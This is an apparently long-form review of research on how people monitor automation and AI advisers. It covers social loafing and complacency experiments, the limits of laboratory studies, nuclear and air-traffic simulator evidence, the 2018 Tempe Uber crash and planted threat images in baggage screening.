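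The effect of feedback is good evidence that motivation was involved. Others in the same position checked more when they thought someone would see their individual scores, so the partners evidently had the time and skill to check more too. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had found something similar in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013). People who believed a crewmate was monitoring in parallel cross-checked less than people who worked alone or people who had a crewmate but expected individual feedback. They were also more likely to miss unexpected failures.

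Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, used a similar task and reported figures that help to separate loafing from complacency. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed the coolant and supervised software that diagnosed and controlled the reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. The researchers told some participants that they alone were responsible for the software, and told others that a crewmate at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses.

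Of the 144 diagnoses to verify, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a crewmate checked 85. The solo group's shortfall of 32 can't be loafing, because they had no partner. It may reflect complacency, or too little time for three tasks. The further drop from 112 to 85 is the effect of having a crewmate. The gap also grew during the session, as people with a crewmate checked slightly less over time and people alone checked slightly more.

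Participants with a crewmate were much less likely to feel that the monitoring was their responsibility alone, giving this a median rating of 1.5 out of 4, compared with 4 for participants who worked solo. They did not report significantly lower motivation. These results fit divided responsibility better than a general loss of interest, although people may not admit to an experimenter that they stopped trying.

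Calling the reduction "loafing" assumes that total effort fell. People with a crewmate were still solely responsible for the chemicals and the coolant, and they may have moved their effort to those tasks. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on both tasks but did not report it. If performance improved, some of the missing cross-checks would look like a sensible response to having help with only one of three tasks. The experiment also does not link less checking to missed failures, because the software never failed.

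Two crewmates together checked 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than the 112 checked by one person. If both had checked independently at the solo rate, they would have covered about 137, so roughly half of the expected gain disappeared. The experiment was too small to show that the remaining gain was due to chance. The published statistics also suggest that the analysis counted each team twice, once for each member, which would make the comparison seem more precise than it was.

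### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

The 2023 experiment replaced the human partner with a robot. Cymek and colleagues recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42. Of these, 22 inspected circuit boards alone, and 20 inspected boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda appeared to have checked first. Both groups saw the robot at work before they started. Its inspections were simulated, using results the experimenters had prepared in advance.

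Everyone examined the same 320 pictures of boards, in four blocks of 80, and looked for scratches, soldering faults and cracked capacitors. Each block contained 24 defects. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and for how long. In the robot group, red marks showed the defects that Panda had supposedly found. It marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last. The experimenters had told this group to find any defects the robot missed and to remove any wrong marks.

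People in both groups uncovered about 90 percent of each board. They spent about 19 seconds on each picture at first and about 11 seconds by the end. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, and both groups said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. But of the five defects the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and people working after the robot found 3.3.

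The robot group uncovered no less of each board than the solo group, so a less complete search does not explain the defects it missed. Searching too fast is also an unlikely explanation, because the solo group searched at about the same speed and found most of the defects. Cymek and colleagues therefore suggest that people in the robot group were "looking but not seeing", meaning that they kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. Some students in the life-support experiment had similarly opened every reading that contradicted a wrong diagnosis without taking it in. Cymek and colleagues also cite a study by Sarter in which most pilots looked at the display that showed the autopilot's mode but did not realise that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

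The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. The reported *p*-value for the missed defects, 0.029, fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06 or 0.07. The formal comparisons of time and area also leave out the last block, the one with the robot's misses. The graphs suggest that the groups still searched for about as long in that block, but the mouse data show only which parts of the board were visible. A person could have used the same time differently, perhaps by studying the robot's marks and hurrying over the rest.

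The two groups also had different practice. In the first three blocks, people working alone had 72 defects to find, while people in the robot group had none because the robot had already marked them all. The robot group may have missed unmarked defects in the last block because such defects had been so rare, whether or not people were trying less. To test this, the experimenters could give another solo group boards with no defects until the last block, and then only the same five. If that group also found about 3.3 of the five, the rarity of the defects would explain the result without social loafing.

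Since the robot group's job was to double-check a partner's work, the defects they missed could count as complacency as much as loafing. The paper's title refers to loafing because the comparison is with people working alone. It may not matter much that the partner was a robot. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second person checked less often over time if the first made almost no errors. Those people reduced their effort by making fewer checks, whereas the people who followed the robot seem to have kept up the movements of a search. Future experiments could measure mental effort by recording brain activity, as Cymek and colleagues propose.

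### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua compared partners of different quality, which none of these experiments did. The participants were 181 professional recruiters, hired online at their usual hourly rates for what they believed was an ordinary job. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. Accurate recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20.

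Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters either no AI adviser or one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or almost 100 percent of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications, eight of them with the adviser, and learned the right answer after each. The analysis covers the remaining 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Dell'Acqua recorded the time recruiters spent and how many times they clicked the buttons that revealed parts of each application.

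| AI adviser | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | AI's advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 8.1 | – | 72% |
| About 75% accurate | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% | 75% |
| About 85% accurate | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% | 74% |
| Almost perfect | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% | 85% |

(The figures for the groups with an AI add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average without one.)

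Dell'Acqua concludes that good advice made recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the 85 percent adviser did spend much less time than those with the 75 percent adviser, but not significantly less than recruiters with no AI, which is the comparison that would show loafing. The most striking result in the table is how long recruiters spent with the weaker adviser. They may have worked harder to make up for a poor partner, which psychologists call social compensation. They may also have needed the extra ten seconds to decide whether to believe the advice. The number of clicks hardly differed between the groups, so they spent the extra time reading or thinking about roughly the same amount of information.

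The evidence that better advice led to worse decisions is weak. The two groups of recruiters got nearly the same share of decisions right (*p* = 0.52). The group with the weaker adviser did better mainly on a second measure, which rewarded confidence in correct decisions and penalised confidence in wrong ones. That group scored about 0.2 points higher on the measure's ten-point scale (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

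In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the 85 percent adviser were slightly more accurate than recruiters with none, though not significantly so. These figures do not support the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

The recruiters would have been right about 85 percent of the time, instead of 74, if they had always followed the AI's advice. They overrode good advice too often, or overrode the wrong recommendations. Their behaviour is hard to call complacent, since a recruiter who accepted everything unread would have earned a larger bonus. An employer might still want careful reading if recruiters could catch the AI's errors without rejecting its correct recommendations, but on average they could not.

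Dell'Acqua also tried to estimate the effect of following advice by comparing the groups with the two imperfect advisers. Following the advice more often seemed to lower accuracy, although the estimate for correct decisions was not significant. The method assumes that the adviser affects accuracy only by changing how often people follow it, which can't be right because one adviser gave better advice than the other.

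The figure of 53 percent for the weaker adviser is also odd. Suppose a recruiter and an AI are each right 75 percent of the time, and the recruiter never sees the AI's advice. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 56 percent of applications and both wrong on 6 percent, so they will agree on about 62 percent by chance. The recruiters who saw the advice agreed with it less often, so either they deliberately contradicted it or the published figure isn't a simple rate of agreement.

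The AI only advised the recruiters, who made every decision, so their role was supervisory. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reliance on advice than about loafing between peers. But its design would suit a peer task well, because it has a solo group, partners of known quality, and separate records of effort and accuracy.

### Peers that use language models

Ju and Aral's experiment with GPT-4o had a genuine peer task but no group of people working alone. It therefore can't show whether people with an AI partner edited less because they tried less or because, as with the parcels, a productive partner left them less to do.

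An experimenter could distinguish loafing from efficient delegation by reserving part of the work for the person. For example, people might write a report alone, with a weak language model or with a strong one, and in each case one paragraph could be edited only by the person. The strong model couldn't take over that paragraph, but its help with the rest should leave the person more time for it. If people with the strong model spent less time on their own paragraph than people working alone, and wrote it worse, loafing would explain the result better than efficient delegation.

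The same session could test for complacency if the experimenter planted errors in the model's paragraphs and made correcting them part of the person's job. Some people might neglect their own paragraph but check the model's carefully, while others might write their own well and never read the model's.

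## How laboratory conditions can distort the result

Experimenters who measure how carefully people check a language model's work in the laboratory usually want to draw conclusions about how carefully people check it in their jobs. But a participant who finds three planted errors on the first page of a report will probably read the second page carefully, while someone who uses the same model at work may go weeks without finding an error and may read less carefully by then.

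The laboratory differs from the workplace in other ways too. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes a fairly typical experiment, in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. A control-room operator works full shifts for years, alongside colleagues, and may lose the job for missing a fault. Some of these differences should make people miss more failures in the laboratory than at work, and others should make them miss fewer.

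### Failures too rare to wait for

Suppose an agent fails on one event in 10,000 and a laboratory session has 200 events. The chance that a session contains any failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200 = 0.0198,

or about 2 percent. The average is 0.02 failures per session, so an experimenter who wants 30 failures should expect to run 30/0.02 = 1,500 sessions. If each lasts an hour, that is nearly 190 eight-hour days with one participant at a time. Even then, a miss rate based on 30 failures could have a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

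| Failure rate | Chance of any failure in 200 events | Sessions needed for 30 expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1,500 |

Experimenters therefore raise the failure rate. But according to *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers whose automation fails without warning, participants who repeatedly encounter the same few failures may become highly practised at dealing with them.

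A higher failure rate also changes what participants expect, which is much of what the experiment is about. If 1,500 people each did one session at the true rate, about 1,470 would see no failures. At a rate of one in ten, nearly everyone would see more than ten failures.

Suppose a participant initially expects one failure per 100 events, and gives this guess as much weight as 100 events of experience. If they then see 200 events without a failure, their estimate falls to 1/300, or about 0.3 percent. If 20 of those 200 events are failures, it instead rises to 21/300, or 7 percent. Real participants may react more strongly than this just after a failure, because the students in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* gave extra weight to the aid's most recent result.

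Frequent failures in the laboratory should make people check more, so the miss rate there is likely to be lower than at work. This difference wouldn't show that people are more complacent at work, because the same person might be right to check everything in the laboratory and very little at work. If a check always catches a failure, checking at a failure rate of one in ten is worthwhile when a miss is more than 10 times as bad as having to do a check, but at one in 10,000 a miss has to be more than 10,000 times as bad.

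Breast-cancer screening provides some evidence from outside the laboratory about the effect of rare targets. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, North American screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while standard laboratory search tasks have a target in at least half of the trials. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, compared the two situations using the same images. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Cancers were still rare, at about 1 percent of cases instead of the usual 0.3. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a three-hour laboratory session, knowing it was a study.

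The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six of the laboratory readers, so those seven were clearly visible. False alarms were more common in the laboratory (27 percent of the healthy cases) than in the clinic (20 percent), though this difference was not significant.

A greater readiness to report cancer probably explains only part of the improvement. If sensitivity had stayed the same as in the clinic, then by the signal-detection formulas, a rise in false alarms from 20 to 27 percent would have lowered misses from 30 to about 23 percent, but misses fell to 12 percent. This estimate is rough because it treats several radiologists as one. The radiologists may also have searched more thoroughly when half of the images had a cancer.

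These radiologists were looking for disease themselves, on images marked by detection software, and were not asked to supervise an agent. The result is therefore evidence that experts can miss a larger share of cases when disease is rare, but only indirect evidence about complacency. It does suggest that a laboratory study with frequent failures could make people seem more vigilant than they are at work.

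### Other differences between laboratory and work

Short sessions probably lead to an underestimate of complacency, as frequent failures do. Bailey and Scerbo found that people got worse at monitoring highly reliable automation as they gained experience with it, and a few sessions give them much less experience than a year in a job. However, the breaks and handovers in a working shift may restore some attention, so a long unbroken session could exaggerate the decline in monitoring.

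Low stakes should have the opposite effect and make misses more common in the laboratory. The students who classified vessels took part for course credit, and the researchers excluded 20 of the 260 because they did not seem engaged with judging the aid's reliability. Employees can lose focus too, but more depends on their work. In Cymek's experiments on shared monitoring, people who expected individual feedback checked more than those who did not, so accountability can increase checking even when nobody's safety is at risk.

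But higher stakes won't necessarily mean fewer misses. Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists missed more cancers when they thought they were reading images of real patients, even though they should have been more motivated then. A person's other duties can also have high stakes. A pilot has good reason not to neglect flying to watch a gauge, and a laboratory experiment that penalises only missed failures doesn't account for that.

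Laboratory participants probably accept more bad advice than working operators would, because they lack skill. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) studied 60 military command teams, each with one person and two software agents. The teams had to detect and respond to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. Experienced operators accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones.

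This is the most direct comparison of novices and experienced people working with agents, but researchers can't assign experience at random, so the experienced operators may also have differed from the novices in age, training or aptitude. They may also have been more willing to reject any advice, like Ben in the earlier example, and so rejected good recommendations too.

Experience may help partly because agents fail for reasons that people can learn. Fan and colleagues, who were interested in systematic failures, concluded that people make better decisions about using an agent when they have even a minimal basis for judging when to trust it. At work, a controller might learn that collision-avoidance software is less dependable in storms and check it more often then. Many laboratory failures occur at random, so skilled participants can't use this kind of knowledge to anticipate them.

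People with years of experience in a job may also have spent years watching the automation work. Their skill at the task should help them catch its errors, but its long record of success could make them stop looking. An experimenter who compares novices with experienced people should therefore record separately how long each person has done the job and how long they have used that particular system.

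Workload in the laboratory can bias the result in either direction, depending on the job. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored poorly only when they had other tasks, so a laboratory that keeps everyone busy may overstate how much people would miss in a quiet control room. It may understate how much they would miss in an emergency, when alarms, radio calls and colleagues need attention at once. People at work can also postpone a task or ask for help, which many experiments don't allow.

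People tend to check an agent less when they share the job with a crewmate, so a study that gives one participant sole responsibility for an agent may overstate how well that person would check in a shared job. It could either overstate or understate how many errors a whole team would miss, depending on how often the members miss the same errors.

In the laboratory, people can usually intervene by pressing a key, and nobody complains if they were wrong. At work, they may have to stop a production line, overrule a senior colleague or wait for permission. Laboratory experiments therefore probably overstate how often people act on a failure they have noticed. They may also overstate how often people notice failures, if workers who can't do anything about an agent's errors gradually stop looking for them. Experimenters can separate these effects by asking people to report a suspected failure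 privately before deciding whether to intervene.

Some procedures give participants more control over the pace of work than they would have outside the laboratory. In the convoy experiments, for instance, the simulation paused until the person accepted or rejected the recommended route. A real convoy would have kept moving, so people would have had less time to check the route and might have accepted more wrong recommendations.

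Participants who know they are being tested will presumably look harder for failures, though the evidence from radiology is mixed. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had previously read in the clinic. Their laboratory decisions were significantly worse on average than their original clinical ones, and varied more between radiologists.

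This seems to contradict the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, in which people found more cancers in the laboratory. Both laboratories used sets with more cancers than ordinary screening, so the number of cancers can't easily explain the disagreement, but the way researchers choose the images might. A cancer that a radiologist spots in the clinic leads to further tests and enters the records, while one that everybody overlooks may stay unknown, so a set drawn from the records can make the original decisions look more accurate than they were. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the images first and then having radiologists read them afresh in both settings. It is still uncertain whether people do better or worse when they know they are being tested, and the effect may depend on whether they find the test important or tedious.

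### What can carry over to work

An experimenter needs different evidence for each of three claims: that automation makes people miss failures, that a more reliable agent makes them miss more than a less reliable one does, and that operators at work will miss a certain percentage of failures.

To establish that the effect exists, the experimenter needs a comparison with people who do the same monitoring without automation. Molloy and Parasuraman made this comparison in 1996 and found that people doing three tasks at once were worse at detecting a single failure of the automation than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. Merritt and colleagues describe a 1993 study by May in which people did worse with automation than under manual control, even when the automation's reliability was low.

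An effect found in the laboratory can also occur at work, even if none of the percentages match. Suppose that people in a laboratory miss 20 percent of faults when working by hand and 40 percent with automation, and that professionals' greater skill lowers the log-odds of a miss by 2 in both conditions. Professionals would then miss about 3 percent by hand and 8 percent with automation. The automation still causes extra misses, but the laboratory figure of 40 percent would be about five times too high for professionals.

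The effect carries over in this example because skill changes the results in both conditions without removing the cause of the effect. If the cause is competition from other tasks, an operator who has only one display to watch might not show the effect. Before applying a laboratory result to a job, a researcher should therefore find out what causes the effect and check that the same cause is present in the job.

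Findings that compare two levels of reliability are harder to generalize, because the difference can depend on a system's details. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared more and less reliable advice, shown with either a medium or a high level of explanation. Overall, reliability did not significantly affect how often people rejected wrong advice (*p* = 0.11). Among people given the high level of explanation, those with the more reliable advice rejected wrong advice less often, by a modest 0.43 standard deviations. The reported *p*-value of 0.02 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04.

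People with more reliable advice also accepted correct recommendations more often (93 percent of the time, compared with 88), mainly because of a difference among those who were given less explanation. Whether better advice seems to make people complacent therefore depends on how much explanation the display gives. A comparison of, say, 70 and 90 percent reliability doesn't establish what happens between 99 and 99.99 percent, where a person may never see the agent fail.

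Predicting the miss rate at work requires the most evidence. The study's participants, duties, kinds of failure and failure frequency would have to resemble those of the job, or the researcher would need good estimates of how much each difference matters. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley and colleagues had 73 people monitor three search displays for 40 minutes. The automation failed only twice, once by missing a target and once by raising a false alarm. Of the participants, 34 percent caught the miss and 67 percent caught the false alarm.

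With 73 people, the margin of error around 34 percent is about 11 points. That margin covers only chance variation in who took part, not differences between participants and professionals, such as how bored or alert they might be. The two results also came from the same people in the same session, so even this one laboratory task had no single detection rate to apply to an operation.

### What the remedies cost

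Longer and repeated sessions give participants time to get used to an agent. But even over ten sessions of 200 events, each person would have only an 18 percent chance of encountering a failure at the true rate of one in 10,000. The experimenter would pay for many hours without a failure, which would be useful mainly for recording how often people check. The people who returned for the tenth session might also be unusually patient.

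If an agent fails only once, late in the experiment, participants' expectations stay closer to those people have at work. Slides on automation failure published by the National Academies call such an event a "black swan", a failure that the user has never experienced and doesn't think will happen to them. This design needs many participants, because an experimenter would need about 145 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 34 and 50 percent.

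Adding a second failure may spoil the design for only some participants. In the experiment by Sibley and colleagues, people's trust fell when they detected a failure and rose when they did not. Someone who misses the first failure may therefore be just as trusting, or more so, when the second occurs. The experimenter should analyse responses to the second failure separately for people who noticed the first and people who missed it, but these groups are no longer random, because more watchful people are more likely to notice the first failure.

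Realistic incentives can keep the benchmark the same when failures are made more frequent. If a missed failure at work costs $50,000 and one event in 10,000 contains a failure, leaving an event unchecked costs $5 on average. If one event in ten contains a failure, a $50 penalty for missing it gives the same average. The experimenter can then divide every amount by 100, including the cost of a check, so that a miss costs the participant 50 cents. The best rate of checking stays the same if people care only about average cost.

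Participants would still see a thousand times as many failures, though, and repeatedly losing 50 cents may not feel like risking a single disaster. The size and wording of the payments also affect how much people check. People offered a bonus for every failure they catch will know that there are failures to catch, and may check more than anyone would at work. Paying them for their other tasks as well would give them a reason to check less.

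Recruiting professionals ensures that participants are skilled, but the setting is still artificial. The radiologists who did worse in the laboratory were all experienced. Professionals are also expensive and hard to recruit, so experiments with them tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. One compromise is to test the main comparison with a large group of students and then repeat one or two conditions with professionals, to see whether the difference has the same direction and a similar size.

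Unannounced failures remove most of the artificiality. In the mammography study, Evans and colleagues gave each inserted case a fictitious name, an identification number and a plausible history, and kept it out of the official results. All 14 radiologists had agreed beforehand to take part. If one of them tried to file a final abnormal report on an inserted case, the system identified it as inserted. None of the radiologists reported that an inserted case had seemed unusual.

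The study took nine months but provided only seven or eight cases per radiologist, so the researchers had to analyse the whole practice as if it were one observer. Radiologists who found an inserted cancer were told about the insertion, but those who missed one were not. Mammograms are also unusually safe to insert because no patient is waiting for treatment. Inserting a failure into software that controls a chemical plant would be dangerous unless someone could cancel its effects immediately.

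Planted errors are more practical when people review documents or decisions before anyone acts on them. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a proposal that companies occasionally insert errors into AI output, record whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the team. Reviewers would also rate their confidence so managers could look for areas where confidence is high but accuracy is low. Managers would need to remove every planted error afterwards, including those that reviewers missed.

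If employers insert errors often, they change the behaviour they want to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared inserting cases with having two people screen each image, as ways of improving detection. In the first laboratory experiment, the insertions changed how readily people reported a tumour, but neither of the paper's two experiments provided convincing evidence that people became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. A company that tests its staff every day may therefore measure how they behave under daily tests. Staff tested twice a year would behave more normally but provide far less data.

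Setting a monitoring benchmark and registering it publicly before the experiment takes little effort by comparison, and it prevents researchers from later choosing a standard that makes participants look complacent or sensible. But researchers have to assign a penalty to each miss, check and neglected task, and they may get these penalties wrong. They can instead register the range of benchmarks that plausible penalties produce. If people check 30 percent of events and the range is 50 to 80 percent, the conclusion that they check too little is fairly safe. If the range is 10 to 80 percent, the experiment shows how much people check but not whether it is enough. To draw any conclusion about work, researchers would also have to register a second benchmark that uses the job's failure rate and penalties.

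## Evidence from professional simulators and live operations

Experiments in nuclear power plant simulators avoid several of the distortions of laboratory studies, because the operators have trained for years, the simulators reproduce the control room in detail, the tasks are realistic and people work in their usual crews. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning analysed several such experiments and did not find the harmful effects that laboratory research had led them to expect.

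The degree of automation is how much of the work the automation does, rather than how often it fails. A system with a low degree might only display a reading, while one with a high degree chooses an action and carries it out. As the degree rises, people should perform better and have less to do while the automation works, but know less about the situation and perform worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this prediction the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies supported it, although few of those studies had tested real operators in complex settings.

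Complacency could produce this pattern, since people with less to do by hand may also check less. But none of the control-room measures counted checks, so the results are only indirect evidence about complacency.

### Nuclear control rooms

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies by their colleagues. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent reactor power. The operators, who were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant, had to help when a system failed. An expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of the process. Jamieson and Skraaning combined these judgements with task scores, videos, simulator logs and interviews. They counted 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track and 127 in which they had not. After specialists examined the 17 cases,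 Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

This procedure could only remove cases from the list. An operator who stopped checking while nothing went wrong might have looked alert to the expert and never been listed.

A 1998 study shows how hard it is to determine how automated a real job is. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by calculating how often and how long the automatic controllers, protections and programs had been active, in some versions subtracting the operators' manual work. The formulas gave results that conflicted with one another and with the experts' classification, and could have justified almost any classification. Anyone who wants to state an agent's reliability in a live operation must similarly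 choose what to count.

The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that helps operators follow written procedures. In a French simulator, people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or how they handled failures. However, the published statistics are consistent with a sample of only six people. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe the participants in one place as licensed operators and in another as mostly engineers, who worked individually and did not have to use the software.

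*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the full results of the other experiment, which was much closer to real work. Eight licensed crews of three ran test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and once with each of three degrees of automation. In every scenario, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

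| Measure | Change as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Time to respond to the fault | Not significant |
| Performance in handling the fault | Not significant |
| Workload | Not significant |
| Situation awareness | Improved (*p* = 0.05) |
| Operators' ratings of their cooperation with the automation | Worsened |
| Operators' ratings of their own difficulty in keeping up with the procedure | Worsened |

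The improvement in situation awareness contradicts the lumberjack effect more directly than any other result, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The test result, *F*(3, 63) = 2.68, corresponds to a *p*-value slightly above 0.05. The 63 degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated the 24 operators as independent, although the three people in a crew share much of what they know. The slides report an effect size of 0.30, but the usual formula, 3*F*/(3*F* + 63), gives 0.11. The same formula gives the slides' effect sizes for the two ratings, 0.41 and 0.20, so the 0.30 may be a mistake.

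### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues made five objections, mainly that the valve had failed while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automation that people have come to depend on stops working or misleads them. A crew whose software still works may well handle a stuck valve better with more automation. A proper test would have the software suggest a wrong step or suddenly stop working.

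This objection is strong, but it does not fully invalidate the experiment. Operators at a real plant have to deal with broken valves, and a crew that had stopped paying attention because the software was running the procedure might notice one late. The experiment was therefore a fair test of whether automation makes crews slow to notice trouble in the plant, but it did not test whether they would catch an error by the software itself, which a study of complacency about an agent needs to measure.

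Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness, in which operators rated how important various plant readings were. A well-trained operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the ratings may partly have measured general knowledge of the plant. The operators also gave their ratings after each scenario, so they might not have worked out what mattered until after they had dealt with the fault.

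Another weakness was that the study had only eight crews. With that many, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of reaching significance only if the average within-crew difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. The experimenters could easily have missed a smaller decline, even one large enough to matter at a real plant. They also did not measure routine performance, so they could not test whether any gain in ordinary work came with a loss when something failed.

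The last objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' opinions. The operators reported more trouble keeping up as automation increased, which the lumberjack effect predicts. These ratings deserve some weight, because experienced operators may recognise that a system would make a worse emergency harder for them to handle. But the same operators handled the faults about equally well in every condition, although a study of only eight crews could have missed a difference.

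The design was also limited as a test of how crews respond to a first failure. Every crew faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so by the second or third they probably expected one. Only the first scenario could surprise them, and it gives just eight observations, spread over four conditions.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), where they stood by their conclusion and again warned designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. They are right that laboratory results do not establish how licensed crews behave, and the burden of proof is partly on those who want to apply the prediction to a control room. But a non-significant result from eight crews is weak evidence that the effect is absent. Their experiment suggests that a very large penalty is unlikely for crews who follow a procedure and face a fault in the plant. It does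 not show whether the same crews would catch a rare mistake by software that had been right for years.

Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also found a favourable result outside simple laboratory tasks. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted operation, and people's performance varied least at the highest level of automation. Uniform performance is useful to an employer, but people who all follow the same automated plan will tend to make the same mistake when it is wrong.

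### Air traffic controllers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that could fail, unlike the automation in the nuclear experiments, which kept working. They simulated a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed, and would be mainly responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft. The controllers still had to watch for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, and the aid helped detect them.

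Twenty controllers did better with the aid than without it while it worked properly (*p* = 0.01). When it failed, they seemed to do worse than by hand, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

People on the two sides of the lumberjack debate can read the second result differently. In a table comparing this study with their own, Jamieson and Skraaning list the effect of automation as zero on all six measures. For performance after a failure, that amounts to treating a *p*-value of 0.14 as no effect. The zero for routine performance is harder to understand because automation had a significant benefit there, though the zero may refer to another measure. Someone who already finds the lumberjack effect plausible would say that both results went in the predicted direction and that the sample was too small.

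The second reading seems slightly better, insofar as the study tested only a single failure. Twenty controllers with one failure each could easily give a non-significant result even if the loss were serious. But the result is also compatible with no loss, and a researcher who had expected no effect would not change their mind because of it.

Another complication in the comparison is that the controllers always worked with the unreliable aid last. This order kept the failures unexpected, but by then the controllers were also more practised and perhaps more tired. Practice would make the aid's failure look less harmful than it was, and tiredness would make it look more harmful.

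Even so, this experiment is closer to a test of complacency than the nuclear experiments were. The controllers were professionals, they had a duty to detect conflicts with or without the aid, and the aid itself failed.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the automation and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its report in 2019.

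Investigators had evidence that most older accidents lack. The vehicle's records showed that its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. A camera inside the car filmed the operator looking down repeatedly during the trip and looking back at the road only about a second before the collision. Phone records helped establish what had distracted the operator. The Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

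The investigators also examined how Uber supervised its operators. Uber had reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. It prohibited phone use but rarely checked the recordings to see whether operators complied. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight, including its lack of adequate measures against complacency, as a contributing factor.

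The operator was complacent by the behavioural definition. She was supposed to monitor the automation, but she looked at the road much less than that required and noticed the pedestrian too late. This finding is much firmer than Prinzel's inference about the crew at Detroit, because the camera recorded where she was looking.

The Board also described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The recording cannot show that the automation caused the distraction. People also look at their phones in cars without automation, and this operator might have done so in any dull job. To estimate how much the automation contributed, investigators would need recordings of the same operators driving the same route by hand.

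They also cannot isolate the effect of reliability, because nobody varied how often the vehicle failed while keeping the rest of the job the same. The operator was alone, it was dark, the route was familiar to the company's operators, and a supervisor was unlikely to review the video. Any of these could have encouraged her to look away. A less reliable vehicle might have kept her more alert, but it would also have had more opportunities to hit someone.

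A single accident also can't show how often operators look away. Suppose 100 operators each look away for a third of the time, and one of them is looking away when the software fails to recognise a pedestrian. The recording of the crash would look the same if the other 99 had watched the road constantly. Uber's unwatched recordings could have distinguished these cases, because a researcher could have measured how often operators looked away in a random sample of trips. Comparing where operators looked before crashes and near misses with where they looked at similar moments on uneventful trips would show how much looking away raised the risk.

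### Planted items in baggage screening

Many airports use a method called threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect weapons, since they cannot do so by waiting for real ones. The software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that does not exist. It then reveals that the item was artificial if the screener reports a threat, or reveals the miss if the screener clears the bag. This gives supervisors a record of each screener's hits and misses.

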